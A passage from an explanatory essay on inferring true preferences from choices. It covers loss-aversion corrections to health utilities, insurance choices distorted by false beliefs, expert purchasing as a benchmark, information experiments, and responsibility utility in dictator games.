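The plus sign marks the weights for gains and the minus sign the weights for losses. Rearranging gives

$$u = \frac{w^{+}(0.9)}{w^{+}(0.9) + 2.25\,w^{-}(0.1)}$$

The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The 90% chance of a cure gets a weight of 0.712, using γ = 0.61.
2. The 10% chance of death gets a weight of 0.170, using γ = 0.69.
3. Loss aversion multiplies the 0.170 by 2.25, which makes 0.383.
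4. The corrected utility is 0.712/(0.712 + 0.383), or about 0.65.

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, give the same formula. The exponent of 0.88 doesn't appear in it because *u* is already the value of a health state, not an amount of money.

The difference between 0.90 and 0.65 could decide whether a health service pays for a treatment. Suppose a €30,000 treatment would cure the pain for ten years without affecting how long the patient lives. At 0.90, it gains one QALY for €30,000. At 0.65, it gains 3.5 QALYs, at about €8,600 each. But the correction lowers the estimated gain from a drug that adds ten years of life with back pain, from 9 QALYs to 6.5.

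The result depends heavily on the reference point, which the analyst usually has to assume. If the woman's reference point is full health, both back pain and death are losses. Loss aversion then affects both options equally and cancels out, and her answer implies a utility of 1 − *w*⁻(0.1), or 0.83. If her reference point is death, back pain and full health are both gains, and the utility is *w*⁺(0.9), or 0.71. In standard gambles, researchers usually take the reference point to be the state of health that the question holds fixed, and some experimental evidence supports this.

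### Do the corrected answers agree?

Nobody can look up the true value of back pain to check the 0.65. But if two methods of measuring the same preference disagree before the correction and agree afterwards, that is some evidence for the correction.

In a standard gamble, people consider a fixed state of health and name the probability that would make a gamble just as good. In the *certainty equivalence* method, they consider a fixed gamble and name the sure outcome that would be just as good. Someone who follows expected utility should give matching answers, but people usually seem more cautious when naming a probability. Sugden explains that Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker attributed the gap to loss aversion, since people are more likely to treat a sure outcome as theirs when the question holds it fixed. In their experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy.

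A larger test went less well. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) had 65 economics students in Murcia value two health states by five methods, each at least a week apart. Under expected utility, the median answers for 24 years in the milder state imply utilities from 0.46 to 0.79, depending on the method.

With two states, three durations and ten possible pairs of methods, there were 60 comparisons. Under expected utility, 44 of them showed a statistically significant difference. Prospect theory with the 1992 parameters reduced this to 33. When the researchers instead chose the parameters that made the methods agree best on their own data, only 15 remained. Choosing the parameters this way makes the improvement less impressive, but several rival theories were fitted in the same way, and the best of them still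 left 27 differences.

The 1992 parameters failed mainly because the students in Murcia did not overweight small probabilities as much as the Americans had. The experiment also suggests that some of the correction may be avoided by asking people to compare two gambles instead of a gamble and a sure outcome. Two of the five methods did this. For example, students said what chance of full health would be as good as a 35% chance of the milder state, with death as the alternative in both cases. The median answer was 17%, which implies a utility of 0.17/0.35, or 0.49. The results of these two methods did not differ significantly from each other even under expected utility, provided that each year of life counted equally.

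Lipman and colleagues compared the standard gamble with the *time trade-off*, which asks how many years of life a person would give up to be healthy. Suppose the woman with back pain expects to live 20 years and would give up four of them for a cure. The usual calculation gives 16/20, or 0.80, although her standard gamble gave 0.90. If she is loss averse, she compares 16 years of better health with the loss of four years of her present life:

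$$16\,(1-u) = 2.25 \times 4u$$

This gives *u* = 0.64, close to the 0.65 from the gamble. I chose the four years for illustration, but real answers can converge similarly. Lipman and colleagues measured loss aversion, probability weighting and the value of extra years separately for each of 99 students, without assuming a particular formula. The two methods gave significantly different results for all three health states before the correction and for none afterwards.

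Agreement between two methods doesn't prove that either number is right. Both methods can share an error, such as people overstating how bad an unfamiliar illness would be, and correcting for loss aversion wouldn't remove it. Lipman and colleagues say that the corrected numbers still need validation.

### Is loss aversion a mistake?

The formula removes the patient's loss aversion completely. Using it therefore involves a moral judgment that is easy to miss: that her extra reluctance to risk what she has should not count.

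Sugden writes that Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker assume expected utility is the right standard for decisions under uncertainty. They estimate how far people depart from it, then set λ and both values of γ to 1. They blame "deficiencies in our measurement instruments" for the departures and don't accuse patients of being irrational. They would prefer to show people their inconsistent answers and let them reconsider, and the formula is for when there is no time or money to do that. Lipman and colleagues also decline to call loss aversion irrational, and say only that it biases the measurements.

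An analyst who thinks loss aversion is legitimate can remove only the probability weighting. Suppose the woman values her present state at 0.65 and is still loss averse, but now gives every probability its proper weight. She would be indifferent to the operation at a chance of success *p* where

$$p\,(1-0.65) = 2.25\,(1-p) \times 0.65$$

The answer is about 0.81. Setting λ to 1 in the correction formula gives the same figure directly. The €30,000 treatment would then provide 1.9 QALYs at about €16,000 each, compared with €8,600 after the full correction.

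| Answer to the standard gamble | Remove loss aversion and weighting | Remove weighting only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

In the last row, the full correction changes almost nothing. People overweight the small chance of a cure, which makes them too willing to gamble, and loss aversion makes them less willing by about the same amount.

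Whether to keep loss aversion probably depends on what causes it. Someone who goes blind may suffer more than someone born blind, so a person who fears losing their sight may be correctly predicting how bad it would be. That argument is weaker for the operation, because a patient who dies can't miss her old life. Sugden notes that Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker meant their correction only for cases where presentation alone determines what counts as a gain or a loss. The correction seems reasonable for a healthy taxpayer asked to imagine back pain, but a patient who has had it for years isn't reacting to how the question is worded.

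Even probability weighting may not be a mistake. The woman would have a fact wrong if she believed that a 10% risk was really 17%, but she may understand the number and still give the risk of death extra weight. That violates independence, the axiom of expected utility that people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment were least willing to follow once they saw the conflict.

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Ryan Oprea (2024) gives a reason to suspect that people make mistakes when they value lotteries. He asked people to value sure payments described in pieces, much as a lottery is described by its prizes and chances. People misvalued these payments in the same ways as lotteries, even though the payments carried no risk. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like probability weighting and loss aversion comes from the difficulty of the calculation. Daniel Banki, Uri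 Simonsohn and colleagues replied in 2025 that many of his participants had misunderstood the task, and that those who understood it mostly valued the sure payments correctly.

Analysts who can't settle the question can report loss aversion separately so decision-makers can see what difference it makes. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* (2026), for example, derives both utilities and a measure of loss aversion from people's answers to standard gambles.

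### How stable are the parameters?

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) asked 4,098 people in 19 countries the 1979 questions that inspired prospect theory, with the sums converted into local money. They replicated the results for 94% of the questions, although the effects were often weaker. This is good evidence that people in many countries depart from expected utility in the same directions, but it doesn't show that 2.25 for loss aversion or 0.61 for probability weighting is the right number for any of them.

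*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Alexander Brown, Taisuke Imai and colleagues, 2024) provides a better estimate of average loss aversion. It combined 607 estimates from 150 papers and found a mean λ of about 1.96. Using 1.96 instead of 2.25 raises the woman's corrected utility only from 0.65 to 0.68.

Researchers disagree about when loss aversion occurs. Some have argued that it disappears when little money is at stake. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, reply that the usual test can fail to separate loss aversion from other parts of prospect theory. For instance, someone may refuse an even bet because of how they weight the probabilities, not because losses matter more to them than gains. They find that loss aversion does not depend on the size of the stakes.

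Other critics doubt the model as a whole. Harrison and Swarthout, in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, fitted the 1992 version to data from their own experiments and concluded that it explains the data much less well than it should. Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger argued in 2020 that experiments contradict *rank dependence*, the 1992 rule that the weight of a prize depends on how it ranks among the other prizes. Wakker (2023), in *A Criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) Tests of Rank Dependence*, replied that the experiments had measured rules of thumb rather than genuine preferences. The dispute over rank dependence doesn't affect the standard gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss, because rank matters only when there are several gains or several losses.

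It would be more worrying if the parameters changed with the subject of the decision. The 1992 students were choosing between hypothetical sums of at most $400, and an analyst who uses their parameters to value health assumes that people treat a risk of death the same way. The students in Murcia chose between states of health. Their fitted loss aversion (λ between 1.5 and 2.1) was somewhat weaker than the 1992 estimate, and their probability weighting (γ for gains between 0.73 and 0.95) was much weaker. *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L* (2025) compares how people value health for adults and for children, and calculates a separate loss aversion coefficient for each.

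### Models that predict better

Larger datasets now let researchers look for patterns that Tversky and Kahneman could not have found with 25 students. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Joshua Peterson, David Bourgin and colleagues collected choices on nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles and used neural networks to search for the value and weighting functions that best predicted those choices. When the networks had to use the same value and weighting functions for every gamble, the results looked much like prospect theory. Predictions improved when the functions could vary with the pair of gambles.

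This is a serious problem for correcting preferences. If people weight probabilities differently in different pairs of gambles, parameters estimated from one set of questions may be wrong for another, even for the same person on the same day. This might partly explain why the 1992 parameters left so many differences between methods in Murcia.

Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) took a more general approach in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained a large language model, called Centaur, on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, including experiments on gambling. Centaur generally predicted the choices of new participants better than the specialised models psychologists had built for each task.

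A model that predicts choices better does not automatically give a better correction. An analyst can remove loss aversion from prospect theory by setting one parameter to 1, but Centaur has no such parameter. Its billions of parameters don't separate what people want from the mistakes they make, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that even perfect predictions of behaviour would not separate them. Such models may be most useful for checking simpler ones. If a neural network predicts people's choices much better than prospect theory does on a certain kind of question, the analyst has good reason not to apply the standard correction there.

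### One patient, average parameters

Suppose three patients all give 0.90 in the standard gamble and weight probabilities in the typical way, but differ in how loss averse they are:

| Patient's own λ | Utility using that λ | Utility using λ = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (not loss averse) | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 2.25 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

The average correction is right for the second patient but off by about 0.15 for the other two. For the first, it makes the back pain seem much worse than she thinks it is.

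An average correction also keeps the patients' utilities in the same order as their original answers. Suppose one patient answers 0.90 and has a λ of 4, while another answers 0.85 and isn't loss averse. Correcting with their own parameters would give utilities of 0.51 and 0.75, so the first patient minds the pain more, but the average formula would still give that patient the higher utility.

Some of these errors cancel when a health service averages over thousands of people, but they may not cancel completely. If half of the people who answer 0.90 have a λ of 1 and half have a λ of 4, their mean utility is 0.66, but using their mean λ of 2.5 in the formula gives 0.63. The error could be larger if loss aversion is correlated with other relevant factors, such as age or length of illness.

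Median parameters may not even describe the median person. Tversky and Kahneman asked their students how large the prize in a 50-50 bet would have to be for them to risk losing $100. The median answer was $202, but the model with all four median parameters predicts $274.

Measuring each person's own parameters avoids some of this, as Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022) did with 150 members of the public in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*. But individual measurements are noisy. When Tversky and Kahneman repeated some of their gambles in a later session, the correlation between a student's two answers averaged only 0.55. A λ of 4 estimated from a few questions may partly reflect bad guesses, so it is usually better to move extreme estimates some way towards the average. For a single patient deciding about an operation, it is simpler for the doctor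 to explain what a 10% risk means, describe the choice both as a chance of a cure and as a risk of death, and ask her again.

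## Recovering preferences when people choose without the facts

Prospect theory corrects for how people weigh risks they understand. The correction doesn't help when someone has the facts wrong, and it may make matters worse, because a false belief can look just like an attitude to risk.

Suppose a woman can choose between two health plans. The cheaper one leaves her with a 10% risk of having to pay $2,000, which costs her $200 on average. The more expensive one removes that risk for an extra $300 a year, which is the most she would pay. She doesn't mind the uncertainty, but she would pay $100 more than the average cost because she thinks the cheaper plan excludes her doctor, whom she values at $100, although both plans cover the same doctors. Someone who didn't know about her mistake would probably conclude that she was paying the $100 for peace of mind.

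An analyst who sees only her choice can work out a total:

$$300 = 200 + r + d$$

Here *r* is what she would pay to avoid uncertainty, and *d* is what she thinks the more expensive plan is worth to her in other ways. An analyst who assumes *d* is 0 will conclude that *r* is $100. Under a standard formula in which caution doesn't depend on wealth, someone with that *r* would refuse a coin toss to win $1,000 if she could lose more than about $690. But *d* is actually $100, so *r* is 0, and she would risk the full $1,000. A false belief about the risk itself could mislead the analyst in the same way. If she thought the risk was 15%, she would expect to lose $300 on average, and she could pay that much without being cautious at all.

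Suppose her employer withdraws the more expensive plan. She saves $300 and takes on a risk that costs $200 on average. She keeps her doctor and isn't risk averse, so she is $100 better off on average. If she really were risk averse, the extra worry would cancel that gain. People who rate an AI system's answer after seeing only part of its work can mislead an analyst in much the same way.

### Measuring what people know

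One remedy is to ask people what they believe and include their answers in the model. Handel and Kolstad did this in *Health Insurance for "Humans"* (working paper 2013, journal version 2015), a study of an American firm with about 55,000 employees. Nearly all of them chose between a comprehensive plan and one with a high deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurance starts. Under the high-deductible plan, the firm put $3,750 into a family's health savings account, and the family paid the first $3,750 of its medical bills and 10% of the rest, up to a total of $6,250. Compared with the comprehensive plan, a healthy family could end the year $3,750 ahead, and a very sick one at most $2,500 behind.

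Both plans covered the same doctors and treatments. In 2011, about 60% of employees would have been better off in the high-deductible plan if they had also made typical contributions of their own to the tax-free account, but only 11% chose it. For caution alone to explain this, the average employee would have to refuse a coin flip that could win them $1,000 or lose them more than $367. Half of these employees earned over $125,000, so that much caution is hard to believe.

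Early in 2012, 1,661 employees answered a survey about the plans, and Handel and Kolstad linked the answers to each person's insurance choices and medical claims. Weighted to match the workforce, the answers show that only 35% knew the two plans gave access to the same doctors. Another 12% thought the comprehensive plan gave access to more doctors, and 47% weren't sure. Among those who knew, 23% had chosen the high-deductible plan, compared with 6% of those who thought the comprehensive plan had more doctors. Differences in health don't explain this, because the high-deductible plan would have benefited a similar share of each group.

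Employees also disagreed about paperwork. Of those in the comprehensive plan, 29% expected the other plan to take more than 20 hours of their time, compared with only 6% to 8% of the people in the other plan.

Handel and Kolstad then estimated how much each belief changed the value that people put on the high-deductible plan, which amounts to measuring *d* in the example. Thinking that the comprehensive plan had more doctors lowered the other plan's value by about $2,300. As they added explanations for people's choices, the estimated risk aversion fell:

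| What the model includes | Most the average employee would risk for an even chance of winning $1,000 | Average harm from the extra risk if everyone had the high-deductible plan |
|---|---|---|
| Health and risk aversion | $367 | $511 |
| Also the tendency to keep last year's plan | $813 | $148 |
| Also knowledge and expected paperwork | $920 | $62 |

Most of the change comes from the second row, which has nothing directly to do with knowledge. Employees who did nothing kept their old plan, and Handel and Kolstad estimated the effect of this by comparing them with new employees, who had to choose. Adding the survey answers then reduced the coefficient of risk aversion in their model by about three-fifths. The survey answers would have explained more if they had been added first, because poorly informed people are also likely to keep their old plan.

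The last two rows could lead to different decisions. An employer may want a deductible because it discourages treatment that people don't need. Without the survey answers, Handel and Kolstad calculate that the switch is worth making only if a 1% rise in price cuts people's use of health care by at least 0.28%. With the answers, 0.18% is enough, which is about what an experiment by the RAND Corporation had found. Both figures assume that the treatment people give up was worth nothing to them. The firm withdrew the comprehensive plan in 2013.

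The method assumes that informed and uninformed employees of the same age, sex and income are equally cautious, but they may not be. A cautious person might dismiss an unfamiliar plan without reading about it. The analyst would then attribute to ignorance a choice that came from caution, which is the reverse of the error the method is meant to correct.

People might also have adjusted their answers to justify the plan they had chosen. Handel and Kolstad think this was not a big problem, because members of the comprehensive plan often said they weren't sure, which doesn't help justify their choice. Also, 71% of them knew that money in the other plan's savings account carries over from year to year, which is an advantage of that plan.

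Some estimates look odd. For example, employees who gave a wrong answer about the deductible or similar details valued the high-deductible plan $98 *more* than those who got everything right, although this could be due to chance. A better check would be to tell a random half of the employees that the doctors are the same under both plans. If the model is right, those who had believed otherwise should then value the high-deductible plan about $2,300 more than they did before.

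Beliefs about paperwork are harder to correct for than beliefs about doctors, because the paperwork can be real. If the high-deductible plan does take 20 hours of paperwork, disliking paperwork is a good reason to avoid the plan. An analyst should remove only the mistaken part of the expected hassle, and the survey doesn't show how large that part is. The people who expected little paperwork may simply have been healthier or better with forms.

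### Asking what the experts buy

In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin for $6.29 and 100 tablets of its own aspirin, with the same dose of the same ingredient, for $1.99. Someone who buys Bayer may wrongly believe it works better, or may just like taking a familiar brand. A survey might miss the belief that matters. But some shoppers already know a lot about medicines, and an analyst can look at what they buy.

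In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) used a panel of American households that scanned the barcodes of their shopping from 2004 to 2011. They also surveyed the shoppers about their occupations and knowledge of headache remedies. They reason that, since Bayer aspirin costs $4.30 more than the store brand, a shopper buys it if she thinks it is worth at least that much more to her. Suppose she thinks it is worth $5 more, but would think it worth only $1 more if she knew what a pharmacist knows. By switching to the store brand, she would save $4.30 and give up $1 of value, a gain of $3.30.

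Pharmacists correctly identified the active ingredients of well-known brands 89% of the time, compared with 59% for the average respondent. National brands made up 9% of the headache pills that pharmacists' households bought, and 26% of those bought by the average household. Pharmacists may like brands even less than the 9% suggests, because a spouse may have done the shopping or the shop may have run out of its store-brand version. The share was 5% among pharmacists who lived alone, though there were only 22 of them.

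Richer people buy more national brands, so a fair comparison must account for income. Bronnenberg and colleagues compared shoppers with similar incomes and households who bought from the same chain in the same area and quarter. Pharmacists and physicians were still 15 percentage points more likely than the others to buy the store brand. This suggests that more than half of the average household's purchases of branded headache pills come from a lack of expertise, though it doesn't identify which purchases.

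That conclusion requires experts and other shoppers to want the same things from a painkiller. If pharmacists were just thriftier than other people, they should also buy cheaper salt and sugar, but health workers were no more likely than anyone else to do so. Nurses bought more store-brand painkillers than lawyers, despite having less money and less schooling. Among shoppers who knew all the ingredients and thought store brands were as safe as name brands, those in health jobs chose much like everyone else, as we would expect if knowledge explained the difference.

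Chefs are a less clear case. They bought store brands for 77% of their salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60% for the average shopper, but they also bought more store-brand headache remedies than average. Perhaps learning that name brands of one product are overpriced makes people suspicious of name brands of other products, or perhaps chefs are thrifty.

Across all 241 food and drink categories in the study, including these staples, being a chef usually made little difference, reducing the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average. Since experts often pay for food brands they could easily avoid, other people's purchases of those brands probably reflect taste too. This supports Beshears and colleagues' suspicion that people who pay for Coke may be getting something for their money.

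An analyst can look for differences in taste by comparing informed people's choices with other people's where expertise shouldn't matter. Bronnenberg and colleagues found that informed shoppers had much the same preferences as others between tablets and caplets. They also argue that any remaining difference probably makes their estimate too low, since physicians are likely to care more than most people about the quality of medicine. They seem right about quality, but a pharmacist may also be less nervous about taking an unfamiliar pill.

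A placebo effect would be a more serious problem. If believing in Bayer makes it relieve headaches better, a buyer who learns the truth will save $4.30 but get less relief. Her original purchase wouldn't have been a mistake, even though a pharmacist wouldn't have bought Bayer.

Experts play the same role here as consistent choosers did in the correction for defaults. Goldin and Reck describe both as reference groups whose choices an analyst trusts and uses as a guide to everyone else's. But experts can expose mistakes that consistent choosers can't. A shopper who wrongly thinks Bayer is stronger will buy it wherever it is on the shelf, so she will look consistent.

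A leaflet also might not lead shoppers to choose as pharmacists do, because expertise includes knowing which facts matter and how to use them. Bronnenberg and colleagues mention a 1983 experiment in which Cox, Coney and Ruppe told consumers that painkillers had similar active ingredients. The information had no discernible effect on what consumers chose.

### Giving people the facts

If researchers give information to people at random, those who get it should have the same tastes on average as those who don't. In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) ran such an experiment on compact fluorescent light bulbs, then the main alternative to incandescent ones. A fluorescent bulb used a quarter of the electricity, lasted about eight times as long, and saved around $5 a year. Yet in 2010 Americans had them in only 28% of the sockets that could take them. Some people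 disliked the bulbs, and others may not have known or thought about the savings.

The experiment took place online with 1,533 people, and its steps were as follows:

1. Participants received $10 to spend and made 15 choices between one fluorescent bulb and a pack of four incandescents, at different prices.
2. The treatment group then read that eight years of light would cost $16 with a fluorescent bulb and $56 with incandescents. The control group read facts about light bulbs that didn't favour either kind.
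3. Everyone made the 15 choices again, and the experimenters carried out one of the 30 choices at random, so it paid to answer honestly.

When the two packages cost the same, about 77% of the treatment group chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. Before the information, people would pay an average of $2.90 more for a fluorescent bulb than for the incandescents. The information raised that premium by an average of $2.30.

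Asking the same people twice can reveal changes in valuation that sales figures miss. Someone might choose the incandescents unless the fluorescent bulb were $6 cheaper, then lower that to $1 after reading about the savings. He has corrected his valuation by $5, but he still buys the incandescents at equal prices. Among people who were close to switching, Allcott and Taubinsky found an average change of $2.11. When they used only market shares and calculated the price cut that would have shifted them as much as the information did, they got $0.94.

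To interpret these changes as corrections of mistakes, they have to assume that the information was what they call a *pure nudge*, meaning that it informed everyone who was uninformed, got their full attention, and didn't affect them in any other way. They describe this assumption as perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach.

Participants might, for instance, have guessed that the experimenters wanted them to buy fluorescent bulbs. To check, Allcott and Taubinsky also told part of the treatment group that the bulbs contain mercury and take time to warm up. The effect in this group was not significantly different, which is reassuring, although these drawbacks may have been too minor to offset much persuasion. A stricter test would be to praise the bulbs to another group without giving any facts. If praise alone had the same effect, the original result would not be good evidence of a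 mistake.

People may also fail to take the information in. When asked how much more the incandescents would cost over eight years, 64% of the treatment group gave the right answer, $40, the first time. The rest got a second attempt and were then told the answer, and by the end 89% of the group had typed it. Leaving out the other 11% barely changed the results. But people can type a number without believing it or thinking about it in a shop, and some people avoid information on purpose.

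Allcott and Taubinsky ran a second experiment at a large home improvement retailer, where information had no statistically significant effect on what shoppers bought. The data made an effect much above 5 percentage points unlikely. Shoppers in the control group may have already learned about the savings from displays in the shop, so fewer of them were making a mistake. Or the treatment group may have been too distracted to take the information in, leaving their mistakes uncorrected. Sales figures can't distinguish these explanations, but a short quiz for both groups as they left might.

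Many participants in the online experiment still wanted incandescents after learning about the $40 in savings, and some would pay much more for them. An analyst who looked only at the savings would have counted all of them as mistaken. Allcott and Taubinsky conclude that a subsidy of about $3 for fluorescent bulbs would help consumers, but that lack of information and attention doesn't justify banning incandescents. A ban would harm people who know what incandescents cost and prefer them anyway.

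### How much should an informed person know?

Each of these studies covers a short list of facts. Harsanyi's definition of true preferences requires "all the relevant factual information", which is much harder to specify. The woman choosing a health plan would make a better choice if she knew which doctors it covered. If she also knew that she would stay healthy all year, she would have no use for the more expensive plan, and if she knew she would fall ill, she would pay much more than $300 for it. Either way, her choice would no longer reflect her attitude to risk. A standard for insurance must therefore assume that she knows the correct odds but not the outcome.

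The same facts can also affect people differently depending on how they are presented. A saving of $5 a year may seem trivial, while $40 over eight years may not. The second figure adds no information for someone who can multiply, but seeing it might change their choice. A standard of full information therefore doesn't entirely avoid the problem of framing.

A deeper objection is that learning everything relevant to how one should live might change a person so much that they could no longer speak for their original self. Connie Rosati argued along these lines in 1995. In 1994, David Sobel pointed out that nobody may be able to know what every possible life is like. For example, not knowing the alternatives may be part of what it is like to live in a closed religious community. Someone who had also experienced the alternatives could remember such a life but no longer see it as its members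 do.

Peter Railton had already suggested in 1986 that we should ask what the informed self would want *for* the actual person. He imagined a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and longs for milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. It doesn't matter what the informed Lonnie would like to drink himself.

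This distinction also applies to the aspirin example. A pharmacist may buy the store brand for herself but advise an anxious neighbour to stick with Bayer, because he trusts it and it seems to work for him. Her shopping records would not show that advice, so an analyst could ask experts both what they buy and what they would recommend to a particular person.

In 2011 Peter Ubel and colleagues asked American physicians to choose between two treatments for colon cancer, one of which had a higher death rate but fewer unpleasant complications. Of those choosing for themselves, 38% chose the treatment with the higher death rate, but only 25% of those advising a patient recommended it. It isn't obvious which group was closer to what patients want, since a doctor advising a patient may also worry about being responsible for a death.

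An ideal adviser would avoid that problem, but might still be a poor guide. Sobel suggested that a fully informed self might see the actual person's limited life as we might see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that it wasn't worth living. Requiring the adviser to care about the actual person's good would rule this out, but then we need to know what that good is before we can use the adviser to find it.

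These objections matter most for choices such as whether to join a monastery, where learning the facts could change the person. Learning that two plans cover the same doctors barely changes the woman. Someone can tell her this and let her choose again, so nobody has to imagine a better version of her to find out what she wants.

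## Recovering preferences when people avoid responsibility for the choice

Erna, the dinner guest, declined the last apple because she didn't want to be the one who took it, not because she lacked information. Amartya Sen discussed a similar guest in 1993. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) adds a visitor to a garden party who spots the most comfortable chair. The visitor would be delighted if the host told him to sit there, but he won't rush to claim it, so he settles for a worse one.

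Sen thinks the guest may be choosing sensibly, because he cares about who chooses as well as which chair he gets. He has no false belief to correct, and no misleading form caused his choice. But a host who wants her guests to be comfortable needs to know which chair he would rather be given, and if she goes by his choice, she will wrongly conclude that it's the worse one.

### What it is worth to be the one who chose

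Comerford and Lades (2021), in *Responsibility utility and the difference between preference and desirance*, split the value of a chosen outcome *x* into two parts:

$$U_{\text{chosen}}(x) = U_{\text{choiceless}}(x) + r(x)$$

*Choiceless utility*, a term Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden introduced in 1982, is the value an outcome has for someone who had no part in choosing it. *Responsibility utility*, r(x), is the satisfaction or discomfort of having chosen the outcome. Comerford and Lades calculate it by multiplying how responsible a person feels by how good or bad they feel about being responsible, so it is zero if either factor is zero.

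Suppose a visitor values a comfortable chair at 8 and another chair at 5, but the embarrassment of claiming the comfortable one would take away 4. If he chooses, the comfortable chair is worth only 8 − 4 = 4 to him, so he takes the other. If the host decides, the visitor avoids the embarrassment and is 3 better off in the comfortable chair. The values 8 and 5 are choiceless utilities, which leave out how he feels about making the choice. Comerford and Lades call a ranking by choiceless utility alone a *desirance*, and reserve *preference* for the ranking that guides a person's own choices.

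Regret can have the same effect as embarrassment. Comerford and Lades describe an experiment from 2011 in which Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg offered people a pen if they swapped their lottery ticket for another with the same chance of winning. Over a third refused. People were more willing to swap if their first ticket was in an envelope, so they could never find out they had given away the winner.

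Comerford and Lades tested their own distinction on 100 people recruited online. Each earned 35 cents for a survey, regardless of whether a stranger got 35 or 50 cents. Some participants read that they would decide the stranger's pay, and said which amount would satisfy them more "because of your choice". The others read that chance would decide, and said which result would satisfy them more. The higher payment was the more satisfying option for 73% of those who would choose and 53% of those who would not (p = 0.034, so a gap this large would be fairly unlikely if responsibility made no difference). With so few people, the true gap could plausibly be anything from 2 to 39 percentage points.

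Comerford and Lades also asked participants how responsible they felt and how much better they would feel about themselves for paying the 50 cents. Adjusting for these answers reduced the gap between the groups from 20.5 points to 14.1. The remaining gap is not statistically significant, but it is more than two-thirds of the original, so their claim that the answers fully explain the gap seems too strong.

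They are more cautious about other limitations. People in the second group often felt partly responsible, although they had just read that chance would decide. Some participants may have wanted to sound generous. The questions about responsibility came straight after the ranking, so people may have adjusted their answers to match it.

By design, nothing depended on the second group's answers. A participant whose answer could affect the stranger's pay would again be responsible for it. Comerford and Lades therefore require that people believe their ranking can't influence what happens, which they call the *non-responsibility criterion*. This requirement could introduce hypothetical bias, since people may answer differently when their answers have no effect.

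### Why more choices do not help

An analyst can't always avoid such questions by letting people decide whether to choose, for example by having the garden party host ask the visitor whether he would like her to seat him. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) explains why, using an example from Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin.

Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would love someone to give her all of it, but she would feel guilty about taking it, so she always splits it equally. If she could pass the decision to someone who was certain to give her everything, she would still feel responsible, so she wouldn't do that either. Now compare her with Vera, who hates to see her friend left out, whoever decides:

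| | Equal split, her choice | Everything to her, her choice | Equal split, imposed | Everything to her, imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norma | 5 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Vera | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The numbers are invented, but no one could tell the two women apart by looking at their choices. A planner who gave each of them everything would make Norma better off by 3 and Vera worse off by 3.

Bernheim and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let *x* be what a person ends up with, M₁ the menu she picks it from, and M₂ the collection of menus from which she picked M₁. Her utility is

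$$V = u(x) + \pi_1(x, M_1) + \pi_2(M_1, M_2)$$

Here *u* is choiceless utility, and each π is how she feels about choosing at that stage, which is zero if the stage had only one option. An analyst can add any amount to *u(x)* and subtract the same amount from her feelings about choosing *x*, and the model will still predict the same choices. So her choices are compatible with any *u*, and adding stages doesn't narrow it down. The result resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, with feelings about choosing in place of the planner.

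Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming that people have no feelings about opting out. If someone would accept $2 to avoid a task that was sure to pay $3, researchers infer that the task itself costs her $1. That assumption may be reasonable for a boring task, but it fails for Norma, who feels as guilty about arranging to get everything as about taking it.

Bernheim and colleagues instead combined choices with reports of feelings in an online experiment:

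1. Participants chose between two ways of dividing money with a partner, such as $2 each or $4 for themselves and nothing for the partner. Economists call this a *dictator game*, because the partner has no say.
2. They rated how much guilt, pride, financial satisfaction and other feelings each option would bring. Their choices showed how much weight they gave to each feeling.
3. A computer then picked some of the same divisions, and participants rated their feelings about those. Applying the weights from step 2 gave an estimate of what each imposed division was worth to them.

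Participants benefited more from any division when the computer picked it than when they picked it themselves, as long as they didn't know the alternative. The difference was larger for less equal divisions. Participants' own choices therefore overstated how much they would gain from being given the more equal of two divisions, sometimes by enough to reverse the divisions' ranking.

This is good evidence that Norma isn't a rare exception, although it doesn't show what bothers people about choosing. Partners learned what the participant had chosen in the dictator games, and when the computer decided, they learned that she wasn't responsible. So her responsibility and what her partner knew about it changed together, and participants may have minded what their partner thought of them more than their own guilt. The method also assumes that people care about outcomes only because of how those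 outcomes affect their own states of mind, which Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge is contentious. It would miss someone who shares simply because she thinks she should.

### Choosing not to know

People who want the money but not the guilt can also avoid finding out what their choice does to others. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, studied this with a dictator game that has two possible sets of payments:

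| | If interests conflict: you / stranger | If they don't: you / stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| Option B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that in the basic version, where participants knew that the first set applied, 74% gave up a dollar to choose B. In the other version, they knew only that each set was equally likely, but they could click a button to find out for free which one applied.

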